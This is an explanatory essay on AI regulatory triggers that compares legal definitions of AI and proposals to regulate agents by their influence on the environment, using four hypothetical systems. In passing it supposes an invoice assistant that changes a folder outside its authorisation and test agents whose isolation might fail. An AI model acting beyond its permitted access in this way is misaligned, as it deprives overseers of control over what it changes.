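# Should AI agents be regulated according to their influence on the environment?

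## What a regulatory trigger is, and four systems to test it on

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to state what it covers. A regulatory trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. It can be a fact about a system, its maker, or how someone uses it. Lawmakers have tried several triggers, including how a program works, the amount of computing that went into it, and the kind of decision it helps to make. Another possible trigger is the system's influence on its environment, meaning what the system changes, or could change, in the world outside it.

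That candidate has become more pressing as AI agents, which are AI systems that act in pursuit of a goal with limited human direction, have spread. An agent may send messages, edit files or spend money, and rules written for programs that give a person an answer can fit it badly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes this complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, before agents were in wide use. Influence already appears in legal texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system partly by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", and the AI Act uses nearly the same words. But a word in a definition may have very little legal effect, depending on how the law uses it.

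### Three jobs for a trigger

A trigger can decide whether a law applies at all. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls this the scope of application and divides it into what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when it takes effect.

A trigger can also decide how heavy the duties are for the systems a law covers. The AI Act uses separate tests for coverage and for the weight of duties. Most agents count as "AI systems", so the Act covers them, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of its substantive duties attach only to systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws already regulate, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can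 do many distinct tasks and go into many systems, have separate duties, which grow heavier when a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act can therefore cover an agent while imposing rather few duties. Gardhouse and colleagues see a risk that this will be true of some agents with significant effects on the world, because so much depends on what the provider says the agent is for.

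The remaining job is to decide who pays after harm. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, shows how one bill can use different facts for different jobs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how it would have worked. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million worth of computing. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans. If a developer's failure to take reasonable care then led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, the state's attorney general could have sued for money.

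So the size of the training run determined whether the bill covered a developer, and harm could make that developer liable for damages. A developer can count training operations before anyone uses the model, but nobody can measure the harm until it has happened. A fact that is useful for awarding damages may therefore be no help in deciding who has to file a safety plan.

### Proxies and how they miss

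Legislators set speed limits to prevent dangerous driving. They regulate speed because it is easier to observe than danger. Speed is a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what the law is meant to prevent. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules for new technologies, takes this example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer and uses it to explain two kinds of error. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches cases that its purpose gives no reason to catch, such as a driver who does 60 miles an hour on a dry, empty road with a limit of 55 and endangers almost nobody. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose gives reason to catch, such as a driver who does 50 on the same road in thick fog.

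Neither error is enough reason to reject the rule. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", and that advantage can outweigh a fair number of errors. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point about AI, remarking that the law "uses proxies all the time". The question for any particular proxy is whether it tracks its purpose well enough, and for how long.

Some have tracked it very poorly. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording equipment, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts the statute as obsolete less than six years after its passage. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,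 by contrast, was too broad. Read literally, its ban on unauthorised access to computers made it a crime to share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. Prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the reading.

Schuett finds both errors in definitions of AI itself. A law that covered every machine able to achieve goals in the world would include programs that play board games, which hardly need regulating. The same law would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal. He adds that a legal definition should also be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply with the information people normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. These requirements compete. For example, a rule to "drive safely" will never go out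 of date, but drivers cannot tell from it exactly what counts as an offence.

### Five candidate triggers

Most proposals for AI law rely on one or more of the following.

- A technique trigger looks at how a system works, for example at whether it learned by reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.
- An influence trigger looks at what a system changes or could change in its environment, and Schuett's suggestion of "the ability to physically interact with the environment" is a narrow version of it.
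- A decision trigger looks at whether a system's output affects a decision about someone, as in Texas's House Bill 1709, a 2025 proposal that turned on "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and health care.
- A compute or developer-size trigger looks at the number of arithmetic operations used in training, for which Third Way, a US think tank, gives the EU's threshold as 10^25, or at the developer's spending, for which Ball and Ramakrishnan offer $1 billion a year on advanced AI research as an illustration.
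- An autonomy or permissions trigger looks at how far a system acts without human direction or approval, or at what its operator has authorised it to do.

### Agents, actions and environments

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an agent. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Read broadly, this includes a thermostat. Later definitions add autonomy, planning, or work towards a goal over a long period. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy.

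Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find a causal effect on the environment in every definition they examine, and conclude that an entity unable to influence an environment is not an agent. If all agents have some influence, regulators can't distinguish between them by whether they influence their environment. A useful rule would have to depend on how much influence an agent has, what it influences, or how it does so.

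The environment is everything outside the system that its outputs can change, including software, objects and people. An action is an output that changes the environment, such as a sent email, a command that deletes a file, or a sentence that persuades its reader. The system's boundary is partly a matter of choice. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* allows an agent to consist of a computer that gives advice and the human who carries out the task. Legal definitions that cover a "machine-based system" draw the boundary around the computer, so the human is part of the environment and any effect on her counts as an effect on it.

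Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also sort environments into three kinds. In simulated environments, such as a game, an operator can usually reset the state. In mediated ones, the agent affects the outside world only through human intermediaries, and in physical ones, it handles tangible objects directly. These categories are helpful, but they don't cover a program that moves money between bank accounts on its own. Such a program has real effects without handling tangible objects or relying on human intermediaries.

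### Permitted, attainable and actual influence

Suppose a firm sets up an AI assistant to file invoices and authorises it to edit one folder. But the assistant's account gives it access to seven folders, and it could alter three more by having another office program copy files into them. At the end of the week, two folders differ from how they would have looked if the assistant had never run.

The assistant's permitted influence is the one folder the firm has authorised it to change. Its attainable influence is the ten folders it could change if it used every means within its reach. Its actual influence is the two folders it made different from how they would have been without it. At least one of those two was outside its authorisation. A newspaper could truthfully report that the assistant "had influence over" one, two or ten folders.

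Computer security has long had a version of this distinction. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly, from authority, which covers all the effects it may cause, including those it causes through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Programs often have much more authority than they need. A game of Solitaire needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score, but on the common operating systems they describe, it runs with all of its user's authority and could search the user's email.

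*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) applies a similar pair of ideas to AI. It distinguishes a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities open to it, from its permissions. A system may have the technical access to read a social media site but no permission to publish there. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case the permission has no effect. Permitted influence can therefore be smaller or larger than attainable influence. "Permission" is ambiguous here, because a limit enforced by the operating system will stop the assistant from opening a folder, while one that exists only in its instructions leaves the folder open.

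Attainable influence also includes means that a system does not yet have but could acquire. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes what a system can do now from what it could do after giving itself more affordances. Its example is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could do so by browsing to an online calculator.

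Permitted influence is the easiest of the three senses to establish, since an inspector can read the settings and instructions before the system runs. Attainable influence takes analysis, which often gives an incomplete answer. Miller and Shapiro note that nobody can predict in general whether a program will gain a given permission, although a cautious calculation can either reliably rule this out or leave it as a possibility. Actual influence is known only afterwards, and even then it has to be estimated by comparison with what would have happened without the system.

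### Four systems

The candidate triggers are easier to compare on fixed cases. The four below are imaginary, but each resembles systems that people build and use.

System A is a credit scorer that a bank uses for loan applications. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI industry. The program multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as income or the number of missed payments, by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a total, z. It then estimates the probability of repayment as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The program has no tools and makes no plans. Its only direct effect is to display this probability to a loan officer, who is free to disregard it but almost never does.

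System B is a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, which its developer offers only for chat. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and five to ten American firms make them. System B cannot browse the internet, run code or open a file. It only produces text, so it affects the world through the people who read that text. It has a great many readers, and Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system interacts with among its affordances. On their account, a chat model with millions of users has more means of affecting the world than the same model with ten.

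System C is a small language model, cheap to train, that a modest business has connected to its email, files and bank account. It answers suppliers, updates records and pays invoices without anyone approving each step. The business has authorised it to pay genuine invoices, but its access to the bank account lets it pay anyone. Most of what System C can do to the world comes from these connections rather than from the model, which fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's observation that the profile of a single underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. If the developer of System B gave its chat model the same three connections, the model's attainable influence would be far larger even though the model itself had not changed.

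System D is a group of frontier agents that a developer is testing before release. The agents work on computers that the developer means to keep isolated from the internet and from the company's other machines. They divide up tasks and pass results to one another, and the OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for this kind of arrangement. Their permitted influence ends at the edge of the test environment. Their attainable influence depends on whether the isolation holds and on what the agents can do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that has a highly capable agent without dangerous biological data and a much weaker model with some. They point out that the two together could create risks that neither creates alone. An inspector who examined the agents in System D one at a time could miss such a risk.

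System D has no customers yet. Sharkey and colleagues warn that risk can begin before release, because a system may have access to dangerous affordances while its developer is still training it. If the isolation around System D failed, its agents could alter computers whose owners had not agreed to the test.

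## How legal definitions of AI use technique and influence

Many legal definitions of AI derive from a sentence in a recommendation to governments that the OECD adopted in May 2019. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The definition lists no techniques, so a neural network, a statistical formula or a set of logical rules could qualify if it produced such outputs.

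### One sentence and its copies

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. Humans no longer have to define the system's objectives, which may be implicit. The revision also added "content" to the list of outputs, so text and images now count. The system must infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that "can influence physical ...". "Can influence" requires only that an effect be possible, while the older word, "influencing", could be read as requiring an actual effect. The new wording is therefore closer to attainable influence than to actual influence. Techniques appear only in an accompanying note, which gives machine learning and knowledge-based approaches as topics that "AI" typically covers.

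An explanatory memorandum followed in March 2024. According to the OECD (2024), the definition is meant to set out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the recommendation. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, so the drafters had little reason to ask how much influence should trigger a legal duty, but legislators who borrowed their wording did have reason to ask.

The US Congress adapted the 2019 version. Its definition keeps the human-defined objectives and the phrase "influencing real or virtual environments" (section 9401 of title 15, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, 2024). Congress added that an AI system uses its inputs to perceive environments, turns those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options for information or action. These three steps describe how a system works, but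 many techniques could carry them out, and Congress defined machine learning separately as one application of AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used Congress's definition, and so did a later order that revoked policies its drafters saw as barriers to American innovation (reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

US federal law also contains a definition of AI based on technique. The defence authorisation act for 2019, which Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces, gives several alternative descriptions of AI, including "a set of techniques, including machine learning", designed to approximate a cognitive task. A program could meet that description without affecting its surroundings.

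The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A legal commentary, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the treaty's definition of AI, which matches the OECD's except that it uses "may influence" instead of "can influence". The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) contrasts AI with simpler software that runs on rules written entirely by people. It also says the definition should be read together with other articles, which concern systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That potential, rather than the influence clause, limits the treaty's scope. Even developers doing research on an unreleased system, as in System D, are exempt only if their tests have no potential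 for such interference.

California and Colorado have both used the same clause to define AI, but Colorado has since dropped it. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an AI model by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", although the law applies to companies whose models meet certain computing thresholds (MultiState, 2025). The Colorado General Assembly (2024) included the clause in Senate Bill 24-205, a law on AI and discrimination that the state never implemented. Its replacement applies from 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

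The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no environment clause. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. Its main duties apply when the output is more than a trivial factor in certain important decisions. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift away from the technology and towards real-world outcomes. That is mostly right, but the exceptions still depend on technique. A spreadsheet is exempt if it requires human analysis and does not use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. A bank that kept a credit formula in a spreadsheet would therefore have to ask whether the formula counted as machine learning.

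South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), uses influence to define both AI systems and a narrower class called "high-impact AI". In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the act defines AI by human abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. It defines an "AI system" as an AI-based system that infers results that "affect the real and virtual environment", which resembles the OECD's approach. High-impact AI covers systems with the potential to "significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights" in listed areas, including drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities and loan assessments. The government can add other areas by decree.

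| Text | Wording on influence | How the system must work | Minimum amount of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "influencing real or virtual environments" | No requirement | None |
| OECD, 2023 | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Infers how to generate outputs | None |
| US Code, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | "influencing real or virtual environments" | Perceives, builds models, uses model inference | None |
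| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Infers how to generate outputs, with some autonomy | None |
| Council of Europe treaty | "may influence physical or virtual environments" | Infers how to generate outputs | None |
| California SB 53 | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Infers how to generate outputs | None |
| Colorado, 2026 | No environment clause | Processes personal data by computation | For the main duties, more than a trivial factor in a decision |
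| South Korea, "AI system" | "affect the real and virtual environment" | Infers results | None |
| South Korea, "high-impact AI" | "significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights" | Same as "AI system" | "Significantly", and only in listed areas |

None of the general definitions sets a minimum level of influence. South Korea and Colorado require more than a trivial effect, but only for a narrower class of systems. Colorado measures the effect on a decision about a person, and South Korea combines its test with a list of uses. No legislature in the table has tried to specify how much a system must be able to change in its environment as a whole.

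### The EU's discarded annex

The European Commission's first plan was to define AI by technique and influence together. Its proposal of April 2021 covered software that developers had built with at least one technique from an annex, and whose outputs influenced the environments it interacted with. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks
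- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The Commission would have had the power to update the list as technology changed.

The last group attracted much of the criticism, since a great deal of ordinary software uses statistics or searches for a best answer. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the governments of the EU's member states, removed the annex from its version of the text. It kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition itself, and explained that the law needed clearer criteria for telling AI from simpler software. The European Parliament preferred wording close to the OECD's, and the final Act follows that approach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues,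 2026) gives another reason for a technology-neutral definition, which is that legislators would not need to keep rewriting it as AI designs changed.

Recital 12 of the Act's preamble still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable a system to infer. In the Commission's later guidance on the definition, the examples of logic-based methods closely repeat much of the old annex, from inductive logic programming to expert systems. They also include search and optimisation, from the group that the Council had removed. "Statistical approaches" did not return as a category, which is important for System A.

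### What the Commission's guidelines test

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) splits the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements. A system must be machine-based, operate with some autonomy, have objectives, infer how to generate outputs, produce outputs of the kinds the Act lists, and be able to influence an environment through them. It may also adapt after release, but does not have to. The final text, dated 29 July 2025, is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, reported on an earlier draft in *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025).

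The autonomy requirement excludes very few systems. Under paragraph 18 of the Commission's guidelines, a system can meet it even if a person has to type in every input, as long as the system then generates an output that nobody has specified exactly. Paragraph 19 ties autonomy to a system's ability to interact with its external environment, not to "a choice of a specific technique". This is the closest the guidelines come to defining AI by its influence, but they include no test of influence. A system needs only a "reasonable degree of independence", regardless of what it can change.

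The European Commission explains the influence clause in one three-sentence paragraph (paragraph 60), where it writes that AI systems "are not passive, but actively impact the environments in which they are deployed". Physical environments include the objects a robot arm moves, and virtual ones include digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems. The Commission gives no example of a system that does not meet this clause.

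The Commission devotes 26 paragraphs to inference, the criterion it mostly uses to decide which systems count as AI. Paragraphs 26 to 39 explain what qualifies. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how developers build a system, so the test is whether they used an AI technique. A spam filter qualifies because it learned from emails that people had labelled "spam" or "not spam". An early medical expert system also qualifies, although it learned nothing from data, because it draws conclusions from knowledge that doctors encoded.

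In paragraphs 40 to 51 the Commission lists what falls outside:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as one that uses machine learning to predict traffic on a satellite network and allocate bandwidth
- basic data processing, such as a database query or a dashboard of past sales
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules
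- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

The Commission's exclusion of the satellite system fits neither a technique trigger nor an influence trigger, since the system uses machine learning and changes how physical equipment behaves. The Commission excludes it because it performs about as well as established methods and serves to make a computation more efficient. Long use also counts in favour of exclusion, because paragraph 42 treats use in a "consolidated manner for many years" as a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, lawyers at the firm Linklaters object that many AI tools also just solve optimisation problems, and that long use is an unprincipled criterion.

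### System A under paragraphs 42 and 49

These exclusions are hard to apply to System A, the bank's credit scorer. The bank fits the scorer's weights to records of which past borrowers repaid, by having a computer search for the weights that make those outcomes most probable. This search is an optimisation, which is presumably why the European Commission calls logistic regression an optimisation method.

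A bank that wanted to stay outside the Act would start with paragraph 42, which excludes systems used to improve optimisation or to "accelerate and approximate" traditional methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission adds that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The bank would take "those models" to mean the regressions themselves and point out that lenders have used logistic regression for decades, which fits the remark about long use. It could also cite paragraph 49, which excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" can achieve, even if the system technically relies on machine learning. Logistic regression is among the first such rules that students learn.

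A regulator could instead read the same passages as covering System A. As worded, paragraph 42 excludes systems that speed up or approximate regression, whereas System A uses regression to predict how a person will behave. The Commission's other examples under this heading, weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, concern efficient computation rather than judgments about individuals. The examples after paragraph 49 are also much simpler than System A, since nearly all of them predict an average. If 92 of every 100 past borrowers repaid, such a predictor would give every applicant a probability of 0.92. System A can give each applicant a different probability. For example, its formula turns a weighted total, z, of 3.5 into a probability of about 0.97, and a z of 0.4 into about 0.60. System A also learns from past loans marked "repaid" or "not repaid", which is supervised learning, like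 that of the spam filter in paragraph 33.

The regulator's reading seems better because it fits the grammar, the examples and the rest of the Act, which lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Legislators who singled out that use probably did not mean to exempt one of its standard methods. But the bank's argument is serious, and no binding text rules it out. The answer could also depend on how the bank chose its weights. If its managers had set them from experience, without fitting them to data, the program would look much more like a set of rules defined solely by people, which recital 12 excludes. The 2021 annex would have avoided most of this dispute, because "statistical approaches" plainly include logistic regression.

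None of these arguments concerns System A's effect on people. If the bank replaced the regression with a neural network that gave each applicant the same score as before, the loan officer would refuse the same people, but the argument for exclusion would largely disappear.

### The case for technique

There are good reasons to include technique in the definition, since the law has to separate AI from ordinary software and can't do so by influence. Payroll programs and traffic lights greatly affect people's lives but aren't AI in any useful sense. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank on technology policy, argues that South Korea's legislature should narrow its definition to systems that "create novel governance challenges". Without such a limit, an AI law would impose new duties on programs that older laws already handle well enough.

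An inspector can also check a system's technique before anyone uses it, without predicting what users will do with it. Developers know whether they trained a model on data, and their code and records show it. The Linklaters lawyers in Conventus Law wanted the Commission to take advantage of this by adopting a presumption that, for the time being, only certain technologies such as machine learning count as AI. Companies would then have a reasonably clear answer, and the Commission could revise the presumption as technology changed.

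The best reason is that some techniques create the problem that the law is meant to address.

Someone can read a rule that a programmer wrote and ask why it is there, but nobody chose one by one the parameters that a system learns from data. Even the developer may be unable to explain a particular output. ITIF's proposed wording targets this opacity and would cover only systems that use machine learning and work from "parameters unknown to the provider or user".

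That wording shows how hard the idea is to put into law. The developer of System B has a copy of every parameter in the model, so the parameters are literally known, but the developer doesn't understand what they do together. With System A, the bank knows and understands its weights, but the loan officer may never have seen them, and "provider or user" leaves it unclear whose ignorance counts. ITIF's proposed definition also keeps an influence clause, so it adds a technique criterion without replacing the one based on influence.

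Defining AI by technique has a larger weakness when a law has to distinguish one AI system from another. Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents have the same basic design, a language model that calls external tools. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, its external actions, and whose rights those actions affect. System C, which pays a small firm's invoices, could use the same technique as the frontier agents being tested in System D. Technique can help to decide whether something is AI, but it is little help in deciding how heavy the legal duties should be.

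### Whether the influence clause excludes anything

Influence is also hard to use as the outer boundary of a definition, because nearly every program has some. Linklaters lawyers write in Conventus Law that they cannot tell what the influence clause requires beyond "the system simply providing an output".

The Commission excludes a chess program, a satellite system and a sales dashboard from the legal definition of AI on grounds other than influence. All three meet the definition's influence clause on any ordinary reading. The chess program changes a virtual board, and the satellite system changes how much power and bandwidth each transponder receives. The dashboard comes closest to having no influence, since the Commission notes that it recommends nothing, but a chart of falling sales can easily change what a manager orders. Because data flows count as an environment, even a program whose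 output goes only to another program would seem to meet the clause.

Nannini and colleagues argue that the clause in Article 3(1) about influencing environments "captures exactly what distinguishes agents" from models that only produce text, namely the capacity to change things outside themselves through tools. This is a fair description of agents, but the clause also covers models that only produce text, because Article 3(1) lists predictions and content among the outputs that can influence an environment. System B therefore meets the clause by producing text, as System C does by paying invoices.

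Defenders of the Act can reply that the definition was never meant to decide which AI systems carry obligations. In paragraph 63 the European Commission explains that obligations come only from the bans in Article 5, the high-risk rules starting at Article 6, and the transparency duties in Article 50, and that the "vast majority" of AI systems will have no duties under the Act. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, where the EU's compute threshold creates a presumption of heavier duties. The Linklaters lawyers largely accept this reply. They describe the Act as "inch wide; mile deep" and expect that the technology in heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, which makes the definition's boundary "largely academic" elsewhere.

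The reply is convincing about the influence clause. The clause excludes almost nothing, but this does little harm because later articles can narrow a definition that is too broad. The reply is less convincing about technique. Later articles cannot cover a system that the definition wrongly excludes, because the high-risk duties apply only to AI systems. If the bank's reading of paragraph 42 is correct, System A is exempt from those duties even though the Act lists its use as high-risk. Simple, old methods can have serious effects in credit scoring, so the expectation that regulated uses will involve obviously sophisticated technology may be wrong there.

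The reply also leaves open what should determine how strict the duties are. In the EU, they depend mostly on the provider's intended use, but influence matters again under Article 6(3), which can exempt a system that does not materially influence a decision. System C is an AI system under Article 3(1), but when Nannini and colleagues map agents that process invoices and trigger payments, they find a high-risk classification only if the agent also assesses creditworthiness. The amount of money System C could move does not affect its classification.

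## The case for regulating by influence on the environment

People who favour an influence trigger think legal duties should depend on what an AI system can change, so the amount of money System C could move should affect the duties that apply to it. They argue that harm reaches people through changes in the world, and that the same model can change a great deal or almost nothing, depending on its tools and setting.

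### The argument step by step

An AI system can cause harm only if its output changes something outside the system, such as a bank balance or what a reader believes. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar who studies regulation, advises regulators to understand the causal pathways that lead to a problem and then get managers in industry to interrupt them. A rule triggered by influence would impose duties at the point on the pathway where the system's output affects something outside it.

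Much of the law already applies to what people do, regardless of the technology they use. Lyria Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed high-tech device. In her view, most technological developments do not require the law to change. Rules written for a particular technology can become outdated, as the US rule on digital recording equipment did when the MP3 player arrived.

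The murder example is limited, because courts apply the law of murder after someone has died, while a duty to test a system or file a safety plan has to apply before anyone is harmed. That kind of duty therefore has to depend on the influence a system could attain rather than its actual influence.

What a model can do depends partly on how it is deployed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out market transactions worth millions of dollars. The same model could power both. In *What rules?*, Gahnberg (2021) argues that the agency a system exhibits in a given context is more of a problem for governance than its absolute capacity. By agency he means a technology's capacity to act without human intervention.

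Gahnberg describes any artificial agent by four properties: its measure of success, its environment, the actions it can take, and the information it receives. Two self-driving cars with the same goals, roads and cameras would still differ in their available actions if one needed a human to control the accelerator. Rules can target any of the four properties. Volvo's self-driving tests in Gothenburg were restricted to an environment of 50 kilometres of road, and Twitter limited the actions of automated accounts by barring them from "liking" posts. Only the environment and the available actions directly affect what an agent can change, so his framework supports using influence to trigger regulation but leaves room for rules about goals and data. He also cautions that the existence of a rule does not show that anyone obeys it.

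How well an AI agent performs can depend on where it is used. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. A later version did much better than the first in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is one anecdote about small sums, and chance may explain some of the difference. Still, a test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to what happened at the *Journal*.

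The conclusion that duties should follow influence needs one more premise, because influence is not always harmful. A program that schedules operations for a large hospital, for example, has a great deal of influence, most of it good. Attainable influence is better understood as an upper limit on the harm a system could cause directly. This limit is most useful when nobody can predict how a system will behave, as is often the case with AI agents. Regulating by influence treats a reliable agent and an unreliable one alike if both have the same access, but a law could address this by making proof of reliability one of the duties that come with high influence.

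An influence trigger would also give owners a reason to be cautious. If the owner of System C capped its payments at €500 and limited them to known suppliers, its attainable influence would fall, and its legal duties could too. Neither limit would change whether the system met a trigger based on the model's training or internal technique.

*Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) makes the more modest proposal that policymakers ask how, when and why uses of AI change society, as a complement to rules about particular applications and existing fields of law. The argument from influence supports this weaker position at least as well as it supports replacing the other triggers for regulation, because the importance of influence doesn't imply that legislators should ignore everything else.

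### Rules that treat a model or product as fixed

Gardhouse and colleagues call the AI Act "artifact-centric", meaning that it regulates models and systems as separate technical objects and assumes that someone can identify each object's risks and assign them to a particular company. They object that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, all of which may change after the object reaches the market.

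Suppose that the business behind System C buys its assistant in January to draft replies to suppliers, connects it to the firm's records in March, and connects it to the firm's bank account in June. At first the assistant writes text for an employee to check, but by June it can send money that the firm may never recover. The model and the computing power used to train it are still the same, and if the provider described the product as an office assistant in January, that description still fits. The possible damage has therefore grown while the facts that determine most of the Act's duties have stayed the same. As Gardhouse and colleagues write, "heightened risks are not met with heightened regulatory obligations."

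Tool makers are also largely outside the Act. A company that supplies the connection between an assistant and a bank is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make the company share information.

Defenders of the Act can point to several provisions that do respond to change:

- Under a 2026 amendment, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and the original provider generally has to help it comply.
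- Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, and a bare disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.
- The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to test them with tools attached, including as agents that take long sequences of actions.

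These provisions answer part of the criticism. They help most with frontier models, whose developers must consider what other people might build, and with agents that come to be put to a listed use such as recruitment. They help much less with System C, because its model is too small for the code's safety chapter to apply and paying invoices is not a listed high-risk use. If its provider has properly excluded the listed uses, connecting the bank account does not change its status under the high-risk rules.

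Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, as a practical alternative to classifying the agent itself. Several EU laws already apply to items on such a list. An agent that writes code can trigger the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into products with digital elements, and one that gives investment advice can trigger the EU's financial markets rules. The EU therefore already regulates some agents by what they do, though through many separate laws rather than a single trigger.

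The inventory is also evidence that someone can at least roughly assess attainable influence before harm occurs. A provider can list the accounts and programs it has connected, but it will have more difficulty listing what the agent could reach through those programs or what a customer will connect later.

Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour, and then at the areas of law that already govern them, such as contract law and financial regulation. They leave the details to future work, so their criticism of the Act is more developed than their replacement for it. Any replacement would need a way to determine whether one agent has more influence than another.

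### How the efficacy scale works

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer such a scale. They define efficacy as an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. It depends on how much control the agent has within an environment, and on how consequential that environment is for human life and well-being. They divide control into four levels:

- **Observation only.** The agent can perceive its environment but cannot change it.
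- **Minor impact**, which the matrix calls "constrained". The agent has few actions available, or its actions have limited effects. These effects are typically local and temporary.
- **Intermediate impact.** The agent has many actions available, or more powerful ones, and can make substantial and lasting changes across several parts of its environment.
- **Comprehensive impact.** The agent can reshape its environment in many respects and approaches full control of it.

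They then combine the four levels with their three kinds of environment: simulated, mediated (where the agent acts only through people) and physical. This gives a matrix of scores from E.0 to E.5.

| Kind of environment | Agent can only observe | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
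| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

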